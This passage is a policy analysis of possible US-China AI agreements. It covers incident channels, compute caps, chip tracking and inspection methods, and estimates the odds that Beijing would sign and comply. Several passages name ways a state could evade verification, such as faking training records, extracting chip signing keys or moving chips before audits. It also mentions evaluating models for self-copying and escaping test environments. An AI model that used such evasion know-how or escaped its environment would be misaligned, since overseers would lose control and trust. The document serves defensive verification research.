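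The American position makes it harder to tell what China is willing to do. Washington has not publicly offered China a compute cap, a set of red lines with thresholds or mutual inspections, so Beijing has not had to refuse them. Xi can easily call for human control while Washington rules out strict rules. When the Americans announced their limits in September, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it was willing to continue the bilateral dialogue but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance (Xinhua). Beijing can safely propose a central UN role because it knows Washington will refuse. The proposal may also be sincere, since China has more friends at the United Nations than in most other forums.

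### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary AI safety commitments organised by a government-backed industry alliance. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to create safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and tell the public more about their safety work. Western companies had made similar promises to their own governments. A revised version in July 2025 gave more attention to severe risks from advanced models and to international cooperation.

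DeepSeek has carried out part of this. Its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025, included a safety evaluation. DeepSeek rated the model moderately safe on its own and much safer with an added filter for risky requests. The filter protects only people who use DeepSeek's own service, not those who download the model and run it themselves.

Zhipu made a stricter promise in May 2024, when it joined OpenAI, Google and others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Each company agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model reached them. At the end of 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates advanced models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. None was Chinese, and Mistral, a French signatory, was also missing.

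Foreign companies don't always follow the policies they publish. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the safety information it had promised, and 60 British politicians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their disclosures and found that they earned, on average, only about half of the possible points. The leading American developers still have a better public record than their Chinese rivals. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade in its safety index, and failed Zhipu and DeepSeek.

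Companies score higher on the index for disclosing more, which Western companies do more often. China also regulates its developers by law, whereas the United States relied mostly on promises, so a Chinese company may run tests for its regulator that it never publishes. But the law deals mainly with content, and other governments can't rely on tests they can't see. Published tests are therefore more useful for an international agreement than private ones of the same quality.

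### The association that speaks for China

Britain and the United States set up state AI safety institutes in 2023, but foreign officials were unsure which body to contact in China. Chinese experts presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and uses "research network" instead of "association".

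Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the main purpose of the China AI Safety and Development Association so far was to represent China abroad. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying, who have warned about severe AI risks and have access to senior officials. The association helped present the revised company commitments in July 2025, but it is not a regulator and has no known power to demand a company's unreleased model or stop a launch.

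This makes it a good partner for exchanging test methods but a poor one for enforcing anything. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already published evaluations of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons and self-copying. American specialists could compare those results with their own without asking Beijing for secrets. To learn about a near miss inside a Chinese company, they would need help from the Cyberspace Administration or the security services, which have the authority to demand the facts but far less practice sharing them with foreigners.

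## What the evidence predicts for five possible AI agreements

Washington can check some Chinese promises on its own, because Chinese developers publish many of their models and American specialists can download and test them. Checking promises about models that are still in training or kept private would take Chinese cooperation, and Beijing's willingness to sign depends partly on what those checks would reveal.

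### What each method of checking would reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. They are whether the developer trained and ran its models as it declared, whether those models meet the agreed rules, whether the declared data centres did any other large jobs, and whether anyone has hidden a data centre. A cheat needs only one gap, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. The paper considers only work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, so smaller violations could go undetected.

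Verification would start with companies declaring what AI chips they own and how they used them. Baker and colleagues consider the list of chips less sensitive than the record of use, and point out that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were. Chinese officials might disagree, because the list would help American export controllers and could incriminate companies that had bought smuggled chips. The record of use matters more to developers, since it includes a model's training data, code and weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model).

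Two governments could protect those secrets by jointly guarding a small computing centre. The inspecting government would supply and secure the machines, while the host controlled everything that left the building. The machines would repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run, compare the results with the developer's, and give inspectors only a pass or a fail. A dishonest developer might still fake a training record that passes, and researchers don't yet have a complete defence against this.

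At least one Chinese security scholar wants checks that keep secrets in this way. Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that rivals should build tools that reduce the need for trust instead of waiting for trust to return. Dong notes that cryptographers can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong also wants third parties to test models before release, using methods that others can repeat. This would address a common complaint in Beijing that American institutions write safety standards to suit American companies. The article doesn't commit the government to anything. It also deals mainly with models that developers hand over for testing, so the proposal would not help anyone find a model trained in secret.

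Detecting secret work would probably require inspectors to visit data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study from the research group MIRI, concludes that most verification methods need years of research but inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They would also see the equipment and might learn who the military customers were, and their presence would prompt Beijing's objection about sovereignty.

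Inspectors could avoid reading code by restricting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger flow of data that chips in different groups exchange during a big training run. This would protect trade secrets, though it would still require foreigners in the building. Power meters could stay after the inspectors left and would show if a data centre used far more electricity than its declared work needed, but they would also reveal how efficiently Chinese-made chips run.

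Interviews are cheaper and need no new technology. Inspectors could question engineers or let them report violations in confidence. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could limit the secret to a few vetted people under surveillance, and that the number of witnesses will fall as AI takes over engineering work. Interviews also face a political obstacle in China, because a foreign official who talks privately to a Chinese engineer looks much like a spy recruiting a source. Having a Chinese official in the room would ease that objection, but few engineers would then disclose a violation.

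Governments could also track AI chips from the factory, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Later, a server could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Using servers in several places can narrow down where the machine is. The method reveals only a general location, and it might let Beijing avoid an on-site inspection. But anyone who extracted the secret key that signs the replies could send them from another machine.

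Security features inside a chip could go further and record what programs it ran. They would give the clearest view of all, but neither government trusts the other's chipmakers, and the features are often insecure. Lone researchers with small budgets have broken protections made by leading companies. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

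### Beijing's suspicion of American chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways for outsiders to get into a device) in its H20 chip. Washington had allowed H20 sales to China to resume only about two weeks earlier, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The regulator cited unnamed American experts who said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and switching them off remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. The official reason for the summons was to protect Chinese users' data, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

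Officials may also have wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the summons isn't clear evidence of fear. But they had some reason to worry about tracking. In May 2025 two members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that one of them, Bill Foster, has since said Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could build the mechanism. Nvidia's trade association had publicly called the requirement "potentially infeasible". Foster's account doesn't show that the H20 already had tracking, and knowing where a chip is doesn't allow anyone to switch it off.

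In November 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee version that lists "periodic" audits as one possible mechanism, and objects that a company could move chips before a predictable visit. A treaty would have the same weakness unless inspectors came at random times. If the bill passes, Chinese officials will associate chip tracking with export controls, which will make it harder for them to accept tracking as a neutral way to check a treaty.

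Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on tamper-resistant devices for AI chips, offer several answers to the fear of back doors. The two governments could design a device together and justify every choice to each other. They could also fit two processors that perform the same check, one made by each side, and lock the device if the results differ. Inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in 1,000, and someone had tampered with 1,000, the chance of finding at least one would be:

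1 − 0.999^1,000 = 0.63

The double processor would make it hard for one government to fake a pass, but a government that had tampered with its own processor could deliberately make the results differ and lock the other side's chips. Chinese officials accused Nvidia of making a similar remote shutdown possible. A device that only recorded what a chip did would be less useful for enforcement but much easier for Beijing to accept.

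### The incident channel and human control of weapons

Beijing accepted an incident channel quickly. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) reported the American proposal on 20 September, and within a week both governments had confirmed the agreement. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), so China apparently signed without getting relief from those controls.

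The views differ more on how Beijing would use the channel. If fear of disaster drives its decisions, Beijing would warn Washington about a dangerous accident, though perhaps not a near miss. If growth comes first, officials would keep quiet to protect a leading company. If security and status matter most, Beijing would report mainly what American intelligence could already see. Washington could check how Beijing was using the channel only by comparing the alerts it received with incidents it learned about later.

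The nearest precedent for an AI hotline is the call that China's defence minister declined after the 2023 balloon incident. Beijing will probably staff the hotline, answer test calls, and use it for an accident already spreading across borders, but it probably won't report an embarrassing near miss at a Chinese company.

All three views predict that China would sign and keep a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons, and China accepted one in Lima in 2024. The views differ on other major military decisions. Leaders who feared losing control of AI would accept a broad pledge, but those who cared more about national strength would want vague wording, as would an army that expected fast decisions to matter in combat. Beijing's refusal to endorse the broader Seoul blueprint in 2024 favours the prediction that China would want vague wording.

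None of the views gives much reason to expect inspections of command systems. The methods Baker and colleagues describe wouldn't help much anyway, because they are designed for huge training jobs, while targeting software may run on a few chips in a bunker. China will probably keep the nuclear pledge, since it has little reason to break it. It would accept a wider pledge only if the wording left the army some flexibility, and outsiders would have to take China's word on both pledges.

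### Comparing tests and drawing red lines

An exchange of model-testing methods is the most promising of the remaining agreements. Bessent expects the new dialogue to include such an exchange, and ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Bessent also spoke after the May summit of a protocol to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors".

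Some parts of testing are safer to share than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) finds that rivals may be well suited to work together on verification and shared protocols, but warns that tests for biological or nuclear dangers can expose secrets. A government that feared an epidemic would accept some of that risk, because an American model could help cause one in China. A government that put growth first would describe its general methods but withhold the results for its best models. One concerned mainly with security would withhold anything that revealed weapons knowledge or China's progress in AI.

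Each side could check much of this exchange by running the other's tests on models that anyone can download. For private models, Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests with Anthropic, using hardware that protects both the model and the questions. But China's record on climate reviews suggests it would explain its methods but not let outsiders into its laboratories. Beijing will probably agree to an exchange, carry out part of it, and let outsiders check the results only for downloadable models.

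Shared red lines would be harder, because each government would have to report its own violations. If Beijing were motivated mainly by fear of disaster, it would accept measurable thresholds and stop a project that crossed one. If growth mattered most, it would sign a general declaration and report late when a favoured company was at fault. If status mattered most, it would also sign a declaration, especially if developing countries did, but it would avoid a threshold until it knew how its models would score.

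The 2015 hacking pledge is the closest precedent for red lines, since it also covered hidden conduct that a government could deny. China's recent change to its carbon-intensity measure suggests that it might also change how a numerical red line is measured. A developer could also hide a violation by keeping a dangerous model private. Outsiders would learn about private models mainly through interviews and whistleblowers, and China is unlikely to allow either. Beijing would therefore probably sign general red lines and observe them when they required little sacrifice, but not let others check compliance.

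### MIRI's draft treaty as an example of a compute cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft of a much stricter agreement. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task until it can be done safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead an executive council. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Member states would also track AI chips and restrict some research. People could keep using existing models.

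The cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example, each running at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations per second, would reach the cap in:

10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

A hidden site with only 500 of these chips would need about two months. Inspectors would therefore have to search many small sites as well as the giant ones, and they would see more secrets with each search. A higher cap would be easier to police and would hurt Chinese companies less, but it would also allow more dangerous models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and because algorithms keep improving.

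Beijing might sign such a treaty if its leaders came to believe they were about to lose control of AI. They would then have their own reasons to impose it on Chinese companies and to accept some checks. Leaders who put growth first would refuse, because the treaty would stop new Chinese models while Americans kept their better existing ones. If security interests decided the matter, Beijing's choice would depend on whether inspectors could catch cheating without learning too much, and with today's tools they probably couldn't.

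The nearest precedent is China's refusal to negotiate limits on its nuclear warheads. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and that the treaty would give up the American lead and could expose sensitive information. Washington might therefore well refuse first. Beijing is very unlikely to sign anything like it in the next few years. If a frightening accident changed that, the leadership could probably make China's largest companies comply at first, but its resolve might fade as memory of the accident faded. It would open declared civilian sites long before military ones.

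For each agreement, the table lists predictions of whether Beijing would sign, whether it would carry out the promise, and whether it would let others check, in that order.

| Agreement | If fear of disaster matters most | If growth and strength matter most | If security and status matter most | Nearest precedent | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes / mostly / a little | Yes / partly / no | Yes / partly / no | Unanswered call in 2023 | Yes / partly / no |
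| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes / yes / no | Yes / yes / no | Yes / yes / no | Lima pledge | Yes / probably / no |
| Human control of other major military decisions | Yes / mostly / no | If vague / partly / no | If vague / partly / no | Seoul blueprint | If vague / unknown / no |
| Exchange of testing methods | Yes / yes / partly | Yes / partly / published models | Yes / partly / published models | Climate reviews | Yes / partly / published models |
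| Red lines with self-reporting | Yes / mostly / partly | If general / when easy / no | If general / when easy / no | 2015 hacking pledge | If general / when easy / no |
| Compute cap with inspections | Possibly / mostly / partly | No / briefly / no | Only if checks protect secrets / if checked / partly | Warhead limits | Very unlikely / at first / declared sites |

### Multiplying the chances

Governments can rely on an agreement only if Beijing signs it, carries it out and allows adequate checks. The chance of all three is the chance that Beijing signs, times the chance that it carries out the agreement if it signs, times the chance that it allows adequate checks if it does both. The probabilities that follow are the author's illustrations for the next three years and do not come from any source.

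For the exchange of testing methods, suppose the chances are 80 per cent for signing, 70 per cent for compliance and 60 per cent for adequate checks:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336

For a cap like MIRI's, suppose they are 10, 50 and 30 per cent:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015

The exchange has about a one-in-three chance of meeting all the conditions, and the cap has less than a one-in-sixty chance. The gap in practical value is even wider, because Washington could learn something from an exchange it could not fully check, but would take a serious risk by obeying a cap without knowing whether China was obeying it too.

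Stricter inspections do not necessarily improve the odds. Suppose they doubled the chance of adequate checks to 60 per cent but frightened Beijing so much that the chance of signing fell from 10 to 4 per cent:

0.04 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.012

That is worse than before. If a better device achieved the same improvement without making Beijing less willing to sign, the result would double to 0.03. This example leaves out the possibility that inspections could also make China more likely to comply. Even so, the gain from stricter inspections could disappear if Beijing became much less willing to sign.

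### Why the incident channel settles so little

The agreement of September 2026 is the newest evidence about Chinese promises on AI, but it barely helps to choose among the three views. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the starting probability of each view by how likely the event would be if that view were correct, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. An event that is about equally likely under all three views therefore hardly changes their probabilities.

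Suppose you begin by giving each view one chance in three. Again for illustration, say that the chance of Beijing accepting the channel was 95 per cent if fear of disaster matters most, 90 per cent if growth does, and 85 per cent if security and status do. The new probability that fear of disaster matters most is:

(1/3 × 0.95) ÷ (1/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.90 + 1/3 × 0.85) = 0.352

It rises by less than two percentage points. The growth view stays at 33 per cent, and the security view falls to just over 31. Someone who was undecided before the summit should be almost as undecided now.

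Suppose that Beijing used the channel to report a serious near miss at a leading Chinese company before any outsider knew of it. If the chances of that were 50, 10 and 15 per cent under the three views, the probability that fear of disaster matters most would rise to 69 per cent, and the probabilities of the growth and security views would fall to 13 and 18 per cent. Beijing actually has several motives at once, so these figures only help compare how informative different events are. Silence on the channel would be less informative, because outsiders wouldn't know whether there had been anything to report.

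### Events that would separate the views

A domestic decision could be as informative as a report on the channel. Suppose China, without getting anything from Washington in return, required developers to test whether new models could help make biological weapons, and its regulator then blocked a leading company's model. Fear of disaster would explain that decision better than concern for growth. A law that never stopped a popular model would be much less informative.

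American negotiators could test whether Beijing worries more about growth or security by offering the same compute cap with two kinds of inspection, one by ordinary inspectors and the other by jointly built devices that report only a pass or a fail. Beijing should prefer the devices if it worries mainly about secrets, but would reject both offers if it worries mainly about growth, because the cap would hold back its companies equally either way. The devices don't exist yet, but Beijing's willingness to help develop them would be an early sign that secrecy is its main concern.

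A serious AI accident outside China would also be informative. If Beijing responded by limiting its own largest training runs, and kept the limits after the news coverage ended, that would be strong evidence for the fear view. If it only criticised foreign regulators, that would support the other two views. Officials might tighten the rules for a few months and then relax them, so analysts should wait at least a year before drawing a conclusion.

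### Changes that would improve the odds

Negotiators could make chip-based checks more acceptable by keeping them separate from any power to shut chips down. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with tools that both detect and punish violations, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A system that could only record would address the main complaint in the Nvidia summons. Governments could still punish a violation through sanctions or by leaving the agreement, though these penalties would take effect more slowly than locking the chips.

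Washington could also promise not to use chip declarations to enforce its export controls. Without that promise, a Chinese company with smuggled chips would have a strong reason to hide them, and hidden chips are the ones a cap's inspectors most need to find. Congress would dislike an amnesty that rewarded smugglers, but it might accept one that covered only chips already in China.

The location of the checks matters too. Chinese accounting firms took their papers to Hong Kong for American inspectors, and AI developers could likewise send encrypted records to a jointly guarded computing centre outside the mainland. Singapore would be an obvious alternative if Washington distrusted Hong Kong. Chinese inspectors should have the same access to American records, partly so that Beijing could present the arrangement at home as equal treatment.

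Both governments could practise verification before they negotiated any limits. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear tests. Each country could set up a small group of AI chips holding nothing secret, run a job that an agreement would ban on some days, and challenge the other's specialists to identify those days. The trial would show which methods work and which reveal too much. It would also fit Sheehan's idea of AI safety in parallel, because each side could use what it learned to supervise its own companies. The specialists would still have to watch for back doors in any equipment they built together.

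A cap could at first cover only the largest declared data centres, with a limit high enough that inspectors wouldn't need to search small sites. Scher and colleagues also propose introducing their treaty in stages. Beijing would want to know in advance how the limit could change, since it might accept a generous cap and later face a strict one. Requiring both governments to approve any reduction would reassure Beijing, but would also let either government keep the cap too high to be safe.

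The incident channel needs the least work. The two governments could agree on a short list of events to report, including any case of a model getting out of its test environment, and promise not to publicise each other's near misses for a year. Chinese officials would then have less reason to fear that an honest warning would end up in an American speech. The promise should not cover accidents that have already hurt people, because the public needs to know about those immediately.
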